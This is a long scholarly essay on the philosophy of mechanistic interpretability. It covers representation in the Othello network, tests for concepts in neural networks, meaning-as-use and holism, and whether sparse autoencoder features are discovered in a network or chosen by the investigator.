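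Under Harding's conditions, whether the network represents colour depends on which probes count as plausible stand-ins for its later layers. If the probes must be linear, the network represents whose disc is on each tile but not what colour it is. If they may be nonlinear, its activations carry information about both. The case for "mine" and "yours" is that they give a simpler account of how the network reads the board and why it would have learned to do so that way. The edits could not separate these contents from colour, but a preference for simpler accounts favours them, and a blueprint does not supply that kind of principle.

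According to Yetman, the 2023 work also found that late in the game the network often computes its next move before it has finished computing the board. By then almost every empty tile is a legal move, so information about which tiles are empty is enough for the network to do well. Its activations still carry information about whose disc is where, but they may not meet Use for those moves. "The network represents the board" therefore describes its play in the middle of the game better than its play at the end.

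Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar board features and reached up to 99% accuracy when the researchers matched internal states with the board without supervision. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. It shows that the original result wasn't specific to one network, but similarity and accuracy are evidence about Information. Extending the evidence about Use to the other models would require interventions.

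### From a single state to a mechanism

The Othello experiments connect a set of activations with a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* asks what else researchers need to show before they can claim to have explained how a network does something. It draws five principles from neuroscience, where researchers faced the same questions about brains:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
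2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the computation uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part makes a difference from showing what it does.
4. Distinguish knowing what each part does from knowing how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice in the light of it.

All of these results also depend partly on how researchers measure them. For example, swapping activations between two runs can give different results when researchers change how they corrupt the input or score the output.

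The paper's distinction between present and used information is close to Harding's distinction between Information and Use, but the terms differ. The paper calls information "represented" if one can decode it, so a state it describes as representing something may meet only the weakest of Harding's conditions.

The remaining principles require more than her test, which applies to whatever activations the researcher has picked. Under the first principle, the researcher would also check whether a smaller part of those activations is enough, or whether the information can still be found elsewhere when that part is excluded. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to the task.

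The paper illustrates the third principle with zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but the song recovers after they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disrupts other areas that normally receive the region's signals, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Researchers should therefore say in advance what operation they think a part performs, and which later states should and should not change when they disturb it.

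Harding's phrase "in an expected way" covers some of this, but only for the output. In the Othello network, editing a state that stored just a list of legal moves would also affect the output. To rule out that possibility, a researcher could edit the state to flip a disc that doesn't affect which moves are currently legal. If the state records whose discs are where, the edit should show up in later readings of the board without changing the predicted moves.

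The fourth principle requires disturbing several parts together. While mice wait to make a movement, both sides of the brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each side can evidently restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. Harding's conditions apply to one set of activations at a time, so a researcher could show that two layers both represent the board without learning whether one depends on the other.

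To apply the fifth, researchers would retrain a network from different starting weights, or test networks of other sizes and designs. The paper cites evidence that independently trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual directions but the same larger regions of activation space. A claim about the region would then be safer than a claim about any one direction. Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of seven models is evidence of this kind for the Othello board.

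These are requirements for explaining a mechanism, and not all of them are needed to say that a state represents something. A researcher can be right that a state represents whose disc is on E6 without knowing how that state depends on others or whether another network would have it. The principles also omit error, which Harding includes, so a researcher could follow all five without asking what would make one of the network's states wrong.

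## From detecting a feature to having a concept

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and, once it has bent far enough, closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The strip's shape carries information about the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses it to control the heating. The strip can also misrepresent the temperature, for instance when someone holds a candle under it. By conditions like Harding's, the strip plausibly represents the temperature, but hardly anyone would say that a thermostat has the concept of cold.

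### What a thermostat lacks

The bent strip only closes a circuit. Someone who has the concept of cold can do much more with it, and accounts of concepts differ over which of these abilities are essential:

- **Combination.** A person can combine "cold" with other concepts and think that the soup is cold, that the bath isn't, or that tomorrow will be colder than today. Gareth Evans made this a general requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*.
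- **Inference.** A person can conclude from the cold that the puddles may freeze and that nobody will need a fan.
- **Use across tasks.** The same concept helps with choosing a coat, storing milk and working out why a car won't start.
- **Report.** A person can say that it is cold.

A thermostat has none of these abilities. Adding a loudspeaker that announces "It is cold" would let it report, in a sense, but would give it no better claim to the concept, so reporting can't be enough by itself. Reporting may not be necessary either, since many people credit babies and dogs with concepts they can't put into words. The other three abilities come in degrees, and there is no agreed number of inferences or tasks a system must manage before it has a concept.

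Bricken and colleagues did not test A/1/3450, the direction connected with Arabic script, for any of these four abilities, so the evidence puts it closer to the thermostat than to the person.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

Jerry Fodor set out five conditions on concepts in a 1998 book. A concept is a mental state with causes and effects. It applies to things in the world. It can be part of a thought or of another concept, as "grey" is part of "grey car", and the whole gets its content from the parts. People learn many of their concepts. Concepts are also public, meaning two people can have the very same one.

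Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned most of these conditions into tests. They left out learning because few people would deny that networks learn. They did not claim that Fodor's theory is right, and they considered passing their tests necessary but not sufficient for having concepts in his sense.

The researchers generated images of simple figures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two kinds of edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consists of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three of which had been pretrained on large collections of other images. They used linear classifiers to predict each figure's class from a network's activations, and separate linear probes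 to detect its parts, such as "oval". To remove a part, they deleted the direction in the activations that best distinguished it from the alternatives.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The name changes when, and only when, a defining property of the figure changes | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Type | A probe for a part also works in combinations it was not trained on | Largely passed, with about 75% correct after the least varied training |
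| Modularity | Removing one part leaves the other parts intact | Largely passed |
| Causality | Removing a part stops the network from using it to name figures | Failed by all five networks |

The 75% accuracy on new combinations is well above chance, which is 33% for layout or shape and 50% for edges. The probes did better when their training data showed each part in more combinations. In a harder version of the grounding test, colour almost always matched the class during training. For example, 99% of daxes were red. When the colours no longer matched, the three pretrained networks still named 75% of figures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

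The failure on causality is puzzling because the networks had passed the test of modularity. After the researchers removed the layout, the probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier that named the figures could still tell the layouts apart. The activations may have carried the layout in more than one way, so that deleting one direction affected only the probe. Deleting more directions also damaged the parts the researchers wanted to keep. Lovering and Pavlick also suggest that a network might have a separate state for the combination "horizontal oval" and use only that state to name the figure. They could not tell whether the networks lacked the causal structure that Fodor requires or the removal method had failed to reveal it.

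They looked for an answer in the earlier layers. The networks recognised the parts before the classes, as one would expect if they built the classes out of the parts. But if they did, a network that mistook an oval for a rectangle should also misname the figure accordingly, and on individual images the two kinds of mistake were only weakly related until the final layer. This evidence is inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that both had to guess could disagree even if they relied on the same state.

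The result on causality comes from a particular set of image networks and one method of removal. The edits to the Othello network changed its predicted moves as the rules of the game require, which shows that interventions can give a clearer answer. More recent work applies similar interventions to concepts in large language models.

### Concepts that a language model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for states that the models could put into words. They compared these states with the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's information available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

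Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a layer's activations **h**. A small change in **h** affects the last layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. The researchers measured these effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them, which gave them a table of numbers *J* for each layer. The model has its own table *U*, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for the tokens it might write next. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens computes

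scores = *U J* **h**

Each row of *UJ* is a direction for one token in the model's vocabulary. Increasing an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write "spider" at that point or later. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to write, rather than what it writes in one particular text. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions, typically no more than 25, J-space. These combinations account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

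To test what the directions do, the researchers swapped an activation's components along two of them and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as its sport, swapping the lens's "soccer" direction for its "rugby" direction made the model answer "rugby". This is expected, since the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. A more informative test compared these directions with the rest of the activation. The researchers divided the activity associated with a concept into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

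**Inference.** The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the first swap doesn't work just because the "ant" direction contains some of the "6" direction. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

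**Use across tasks.** The researchers applied the same swap, from "France" to "China", to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. This is better evidence of a concept than any single answer, because a mere association between "China" and "Beijing" would not explain why the same state leads to Beijing in one prompt and Asia in another. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Countries did best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail where the original direction had been only weakly active, so the model may represent some of these concepts in states that the lens doesn't capture.

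These are the kinds of causal effect that Lovering and Pavlick's networks had failed to show, although the models, the concepts and the methods all differ. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Request | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
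| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the addition of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The swapped state controls the model's statements and inferences about the language, but the model can write Spanish without relying on it, so no single state accounts for everything the model can do with Spanish. A person who called a passage French but kept writing it in Spanish would seem not to understand one of the two words. But the researchers caused the model's mismatch by swapping the state, so it isn't evidence of confusion in normal use.

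They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Anthropic summarises the effect as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too broad, because the model still did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems also held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

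The evidence on whether models combine concepts is the weakest. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the contents as an unordered collection. Lovering and Pavlick's figures had the same limitation, since "oval and horizontal" means the same in either order. Neither study could distinguish a system that understands the difference between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from one that only registers John, Mary and love. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express.

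The invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) differ over how much to conclude from the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, see close parallels with human conscious processing but also important differences. Butlin and three co-authors are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether language models have conscious experience. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on another model. The questions about the brain, the workspace and consciousness do not have to be settled before the swaps can count as evidence that some states are available for both report and reasoning.

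### Meaning as use

The swaps identify a state by what the rest of the network does with it. Lewis Smith makes a more general claim, adapted from Wittgenstein's remark about words, that the meaning of an internal state is its use in the network. He gives the example of a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times may store a number, add one to it after each repetition, and stop when it reaches ten. The program depends on this counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. If a network contained such a state, the texts on which it was most active might have nothing in common. Researchers would have to work out the procedure the state belongs to in order to understand it.

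Gurnee and colleagues studied a number that does correspond to something in the input, the length of a line of text, which a language model has to track to know where to break the line. When the model was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from "F" to "S". The thermostat has no way of making its reading available for new purposes like these.

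A state's use can also vary with its position in the network. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which a model read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but did not name France. The model then had to name the implied country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing "France" from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" in the second, where it was supposed to avoid it. Although both states are labeled "France", the later one seems to prepare the word for output, while the earlier one seems to help the model avoid saying it.

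Inferentialism, the view of Sellars and Brandom, also explains content by role. It holds that what follows from applying a concept helps to fix which concept it is. The clearest example is "and". Someone understands the word if they can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and can infer each of them from "A and B". Like the loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input, "and" has a clear role, and we don't need to find an object it stands for.

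But a state's use in a network consists of what it causes, whereas inferentialists care about what *ought* to follow from it. If a model's "spider" state reliably led it to answer "six legs", that would be part of the state's use, and by Smith's principle alone part of its meaning. An inferentialist would judge the model by a public standard and say it had drawn the wrong conclusion about spiders. The difference matters most in a system that learned by predicting text, because the words that tend to come next are not always the ones that follow logically. Researchers can use Smith's principle to look for a state's meaning in its effects, and the inferentialist standard to decide whether those effects are those of a particular concept.

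### Concepts that people do not have

A network may also rely on a distinction for which there is no public standard. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, introduced the term "functional concept proxies" for structures inside a network that give it some of the abilities people get from having a concept. For example, a network that classifies particle collisions might have a proxy for some kind of particle, meaning that it can sort and predict much as a physicist using the concept would. We can say this without deciding whether the network understands what a particle is.

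Boge points out that some proxies may correspond to features that researchers don't understand. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them was like Clever Hans. An actually smart Hans is a network that succeeds by finding a real pattern in the data, though its users don't know what the pattern is.

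Timo Freiesleben similarly argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that a network may learn both human and non-human concepts. Many machine-learning researchers assume instead that a network must learn human concepts to perform complex tasks. The possibility of non-human concepts is worth taking seriously because the distinctions that reduce the loss need not be human ones. It is harder to show that a particular network has learned a non-human concept. A direction that matches no familiar concept might represent a non-human one, but it might also represent a mixture of familiar concepts or an internal variable such as a loop counter.

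Agreement with people about actual examples does not show that a network shares their concept. Because unicorns don't exist, for example, "horse" and "horse or unicorn" apply to the same actual animals. Researchers would also have to compare how the network and people treat unusual cases and what they infer from them.

### Whether two systems can share a concept

If a concept depends on its role, it is hard to see how two systems could have the same one. Suppose the concept of a spider depends on everything a thinker would infer from the fact that something is a spider. Someone who thinks spiders make good pets and someone who doesn't would draw different inferences, so they would have different concepts. They couldn't even disagree about spiders, because they would mean different things by the word. By the same reasoning, training a language model on one more fact about spiders would give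 it a new concept of a spider, and of everything connected with spiders.

This is a problem for holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in the 1990s, and holism conflicts with Fodor's requirement that concepts be public. A holist might reply that only some inferences belong to the concept, such as the one from "spider" to "animal", but this requires separating meaning from belief, which Quine doubted anyone could do. A holist could also reply that two people's concepts can be similar without being identical. Fodor and Lepore object that this requires a measure of similarity that applies to both people, and two words that are close on one measure may be far apart on another.

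*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) defends an answer based on how researchers compare language models. Each model places words in a space, with words of similar meaning close together. Two models' spaces may have different axes and even different numbers of dimensions, so comparing a word's coordinates directly is useless. Researchers can instead compare its nearest neighbours. For example, if the five words closest to "spider" are "insect", "web", "scorpion", "ant" and "beetle" in one model, and four of these are also among the closest five in another, then "spider" has much the same position relative to other words in both models. The pattern of distances between words is what matters, and it can be the same in two very different spaces.

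On this account, two systems can share a meaning to different degrees, and a single new belief about spiders need not change much. But the comparison relies on both models using the same words. To compare unlabelled directions in two networks, researchers would first have to work out which directions correspond. Words with the same neighbours also don't necessarily support the same inferences. "Hot" and "cold" tend to be neighbours because they occur in similar sentences, although each rules out the other. Shared neighbours are therefore better evidence that two models organise their vocabulary alike than that either has the concepts people have.

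Sparse autoencoders suggest a way to avoid holism. If the meaning of "king" were made up of features such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader", two systems with those features could share the meaning, whatever else they believed. Grindrod doubts that the features found so far can play this role. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Some strips will be identical and could be used to rebuild several words, but they aren't parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, directions that can be used to rebuild a network's activations aren't necessarily units of meaning.

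Many of the directions have recognisable interpretations, unlike the strips. But when Grindrod looked up "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of the word's four main features was for forms of "grow", which does little to break the meaning into parts. The other three concerned the ending "-ing", the first person and verbs to do with the body.

Fodor had raised a more general difficulty for such views. If "red" means "coloured" plus some further feature, that feature must already pick out only red things, so "coloured" adds nothing. Features that vary in strength make this worse, since it isn't clear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal" in it.

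Grindrod concludes that features are further items alongside words, with neighbours of their own, rather than parts of word meanings. This preserves the holist picture if features are separate and countable. But there is always another direction between any two, which suggests that they are not. Grindrod replies that we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning.

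This reply relies on human intuitions about meaning, which are a poor guide if networks can have concepts that people lack. The direction halfway between salt and air conditioning might affect a network's output even though nobody could say what it stood for. A better test would be to intervene on activity along that direction. If this had effects that the salt and air conditioning directions did not already explain, that would be some reason to count the halfway direction as a separate feature.

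## Whether features are found in the network or chosen by the investigator

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions for researchers to name. These directions may be parts that the network already had, or they may be only one of many ways to divide up the network's activity. Researchers can look for evidence by retraining the autoencoder under different conditions. If the network already had these parts, the list should be much the same each time.

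### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the boldest form of the view that features are there to be found. According to this hypothesis, the network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, and each of these directions stands for one property that people can understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the network completely. Some safety researchers have proposed checking that every feature on such a list is harmless, but Smith points out that this plan makes little sense if the hypothesis is false.

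Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent *some* properties along directions, but finding many such directions doesn't show that the network contains nothing else. A network could also compute entirely with directions that mean little to people, such as one for a loop counter. The network that adds modulo 113 doesn't fit the strong hypothesis well, because it represents each number by points on circles, and a circle takes two directions. One could widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but Smith notes that people often rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer.

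He gives an example of how a list can go wrong. Suppose a network has one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, six in all. A sparse autoencoder with room for more entries might learn nine directions instead, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A little arithmetic shows why. Let **r** and **c** be the directions for "red" and "circle", at right angles and of length 1, and suppose that a red circle produces the activation **r** + **c**:

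| List | Entries | Active for a red circle | Total size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | **r** and **c** | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | (**r** + **c**)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both lists rebuild the activation exactly, but training penalises the total size of the coefficients, so it favours the list of nine combinations. This longer list is less informative, because none of its entries represents what a red circle and a red square have in common. A large enough autoencoder could give every text in its training data its own entry.

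When Smith later reviewed his essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong, mainly because of the regress about how a feature could itself understand a concept. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format and leave open what they mean, though he doubts that claim too. He now values sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration and approximation. He had also pointed out that the stronger versions of the hypothesis predict that large, well-tuned autoencoders should converge on one true list of features, and said he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

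### Repeating the training

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. In lists of about 131,000 entries for one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were common to different seeds. They saw the same effect in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders that penalise the size of the coefficients were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each input. They concluded that such a list is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete, universal inventory of what the model uses.

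To decide whether two entries match, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between their directions and require at least 0.7, which means an angle of no more than about 46°. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one list at random, and no pair then reached 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter rule. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each entry and another for rebuilding the activation from it, and this rule requires both to match the same partner.

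The share of matching entries depends heavily on settings researchers choose. Lim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 entries on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and counted an entry as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. About 64% were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 entries at once, 56% when it could use 128, and only 3% when it could use 256. With 256, most entries were almost never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

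In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few entries were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Deleting stable entries also worsened GPT-2's predictions more than deleting unstable ones. The researchers deleted some entries' contributions, gave GPT-2 the resulting activations and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. The effect of deleting stable entries was much larger even though the researchers deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries are active less often. Automatically generated explanations of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared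 in 39% of explanations for unstable entries and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable entries and 32% for stable ones.

The unstable entries did not recur individually, but in every run they lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues think that autoencoders often describe this same subspace using different directions, as two surveyors might map one field using different axes. In artificial data that they made from known directions, the autoencoders found the right subspace but not the individual directions. An entry's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that the network has no definite directions there, since the method may be unable to pick them out.

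Stable entries agree across runs in when they are active as well as in where they point. Lim and colleagues found that matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while an entry's second-best match showed almost no correlation with it. Agreement in direction alone could have a similarly uninteresting explanation, because if a region is crowded with entries, every run will have some direction within 46° of a given one. Entries in crowded regions were the most stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

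### Entries that change with the size of the list

Researchers also have to choose the length of the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) argued that no length gives the basic units, because the entries change with the length and entries from different lists can be merged. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers either look for basic units by other methods or choose a length that suits the task.

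*A Is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, describes a related problem. Suppose a network has a direction **s** for words beginning with S and a direction **t** for the word "short", so that "short" produces **s** + **t**. A list with separate entries for **s** and **t** needs two active entries for this word. A list with an entry for **s** + **t** needs only one, so training favours it. The entry for words beginning with S then stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they found it in hundreds of sparse autoencoders. It may also be why the direction connected with Arabic script was sometimes inactive on the prefix "al-". Absorption would be dangerous in a safety monitor, because an entry labelled "deception" could miss the kinds of deception common enough to get their own entries.

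Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a similar pattern in Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns each text into a single list of numbers. They looked for the entry that best picked out inputs beginning with A, and measured how often it was active on inputs with four particular beginnings:

| Entries in the list | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
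| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized list, separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of what the general entry had covered. The largest list had the general entry again, along with specific entries for all four beginnings. Chanin and colleagues had suggested that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to eliminate absorption. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that the dip in the middle also disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many entries at once as the largest one.

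### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues' experiments test a theory on which there *is* one true list. It assumes that the model's representation of any input *x* is a sum

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)**a**₁ + *z*₂(*x*)**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ(*x*)**a**ₘ

in which no more than *K* of the *z*'s are above zero for any one input. The *z*'s are the atomic features, and the **a**'s are their directions. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other list can describe them all exactly with fewer than *K* active entries. A shorter list has to use at least 2*K* entries for some inputs.

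They explain the idea by analogy with words. Someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk might save effort by coining "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then require another word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. Keeping "tree" and "sidewalk" as separate words saves more effort in the long run.

The theorem doesn't apply to Smith's coloured shapes, which the nine combinations describe exactly with one active entry instead of two, because the inputs aren't varied enough. Nothing in the example is both red and blue, and colour and shape always have the same strength. If a strong "red" could occur with a weak "circle", a single direction for "red circle" could not rebuild every case. Whether the proof of a unique list applies to real text therefore depends on how freely features combine there, which is an empirical question.

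A second theorem concerns lists that are too short to hold every atom. With the right sparsity, such a list should recover the most common atoms first, and longer lists should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with lists of 512 to 131,072 entries for Gemini Embedding 2 and for an embedding model from Nvidia:

- About 70% of the directions in lists of 4,096 entries had a match in every one of the five longer lists.
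- Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparse descriptions, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- In the longest lists for the two models, about 11,000 entries were active on much the same texts. This is roughly 8% of each list, and the figure rises to about 27,000 under a looser standard.

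These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the lists are arbitrary. But the theory assumes that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness theorem does not prove that they do. The matches could also arise because all the autoencoders are trained to produce sparse descriptions and all the texts share certain regularities. The tests used finished embeddings and did not examine whether a model relies on its atoms in further computation.

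Even if there are atoms, the data may not settle all their directions. Suppose a child feature such as "jazz" is active only when its parent "music" is. Then for any number λ that is zero or more,

*z*ₚ**p** + *z*ₖ**k** = (*z*ₚ + λ*z*ₖ)**p** + *z*ₖ(**k** − λ**p**)

where **p** is the parent's direction and **k** the child's. The right-hand side rebuilds the same activation with a different direction for "jazz". Both features are active on the same texts as before, so the data fix when the child is active but not its direction. In the terms used earlier, the content may be settled while the vehicle remains partly a matter of choice.

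### A test for false discoveries

Someone who examines thousands of entries will find some that seem connected with a given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method to limit such mistakes. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia-70M and recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each entry he generated a fake, or "knockoff", which has the same correlations with the other entries but no information of its own about the labels. A simple classifier then received the real entries and the fakes together. An entry's score is

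*W* = |weight of the real entry| − |weight of its fake|

If an entry carries no information about sentiment, its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that no more than about 10% of the selected entries should be false discoveries, and 129 of the 512 passed.

Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support such a general conclusion. An entry that reliably detects commas would fail, because commas have little to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. The entries that passed carry information about sentiment, but he did not intervene on the model to find out whether it uses them. The 10% limit also assumes that the entries' activity follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation because the activity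 is often exactly zero.

"Real" therefore means something different in each of these studies:

| Study | What makes an entry real | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | It recurs with a different random seed | 30% in Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | It recurs in nearly every one of 95 other runs | Many, with a separate group that almost never recurs |
| Peng and colleagues | It belongs to the unique sparse list, which persistence in longer lists would indicate | About 70% of lists of 4,096 |
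| Enkhbayar | It adds information about a chosen label | 25% of the 512 most active |

An entry could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the percentages can't be averaged into a single estimate of what share of a list's entries are real.

### Realism and theoretical posits

Scientific realists hold that our best-supported theories are at least approximately true, and that the things they posit exist independently of us. Their best evidence about networks is the group of stable entries. It would be a strange coincidence if a direction appeared in nearly every run, survived in much longer lists and mattered to the model's predictions, but was only an artefact of the method. A realist doesn't have to defend the strong feature hypothesis or every entry on a list, and can believe in a region that recurs even when the individual directions in it don't.

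A critic can reply that the runs are not independent evidence, because every sparse autoencoder is designed to find the same kind of description. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also produce entries with plausible explanations. Those networks had learned nothing, so some of the patterns must come from the text. A realist therefore needs evidence from outside the method, such as interventions on the network.

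Neuroscientists have also faced the question of whether interventions can establish that representations exist without help from a theory. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) discusses claims that neuroscientists have observed and manipulated representations in the brain, and so no longer need to posit them. The argument from manipulation goes back to Ian Hacking, who became convinced that electrons exist because physicists could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge.

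Drayson accepts that experimenters manipulate neurons. In one study, experimenters electrically stimulated neurons that respond to motion in a certain direction, and monkeys then moved their eyes that way more often. But someone who thinks the brain has no representations can accept this result. To call the neurons' activity a representation, we need a theory of what gives it content. She concludes that we should believe in neural representations to the extent that theories that posit them explain the evidence better than theories that don't.

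She sets artificial systems aside, but her argument applies to them too. Networks are easier to study in that researchers can read every activation exactly and change any one of them, whereas brain scans require a long chain of inference. But activations are numbers, and the claim that a number stands for Arabic script is still an inference from a theory of representation, such as Harding's conditions. The claim that two autoencoders have found the same feature likewise depends on a rule about how similar two directions must be. Realists can accept that features are posits, but they then need to argue that explanations in terms of features do better than explanations without them.

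### Accepting a list without believing in it

According to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, we can accept a theory because it is right about what people can observe, while remaining agnostic about the rest. An empiricist about networks would use a list of features to predict activations and outputs without believing that the network is really divided into those features.

The case that investigators choose features is strongest where different lists of features do equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that a trained sparse autoencoder is evidence that one sparse set of directions rebuilds the activations, but not that it is the only such set. They recommend stating which rival hypotheses the available experiments cannot tell apart. Lists that seem equivalent when researchers only record activations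 may turn out to differ when they intervene, just as two iron filings, one of them magnetised, can look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

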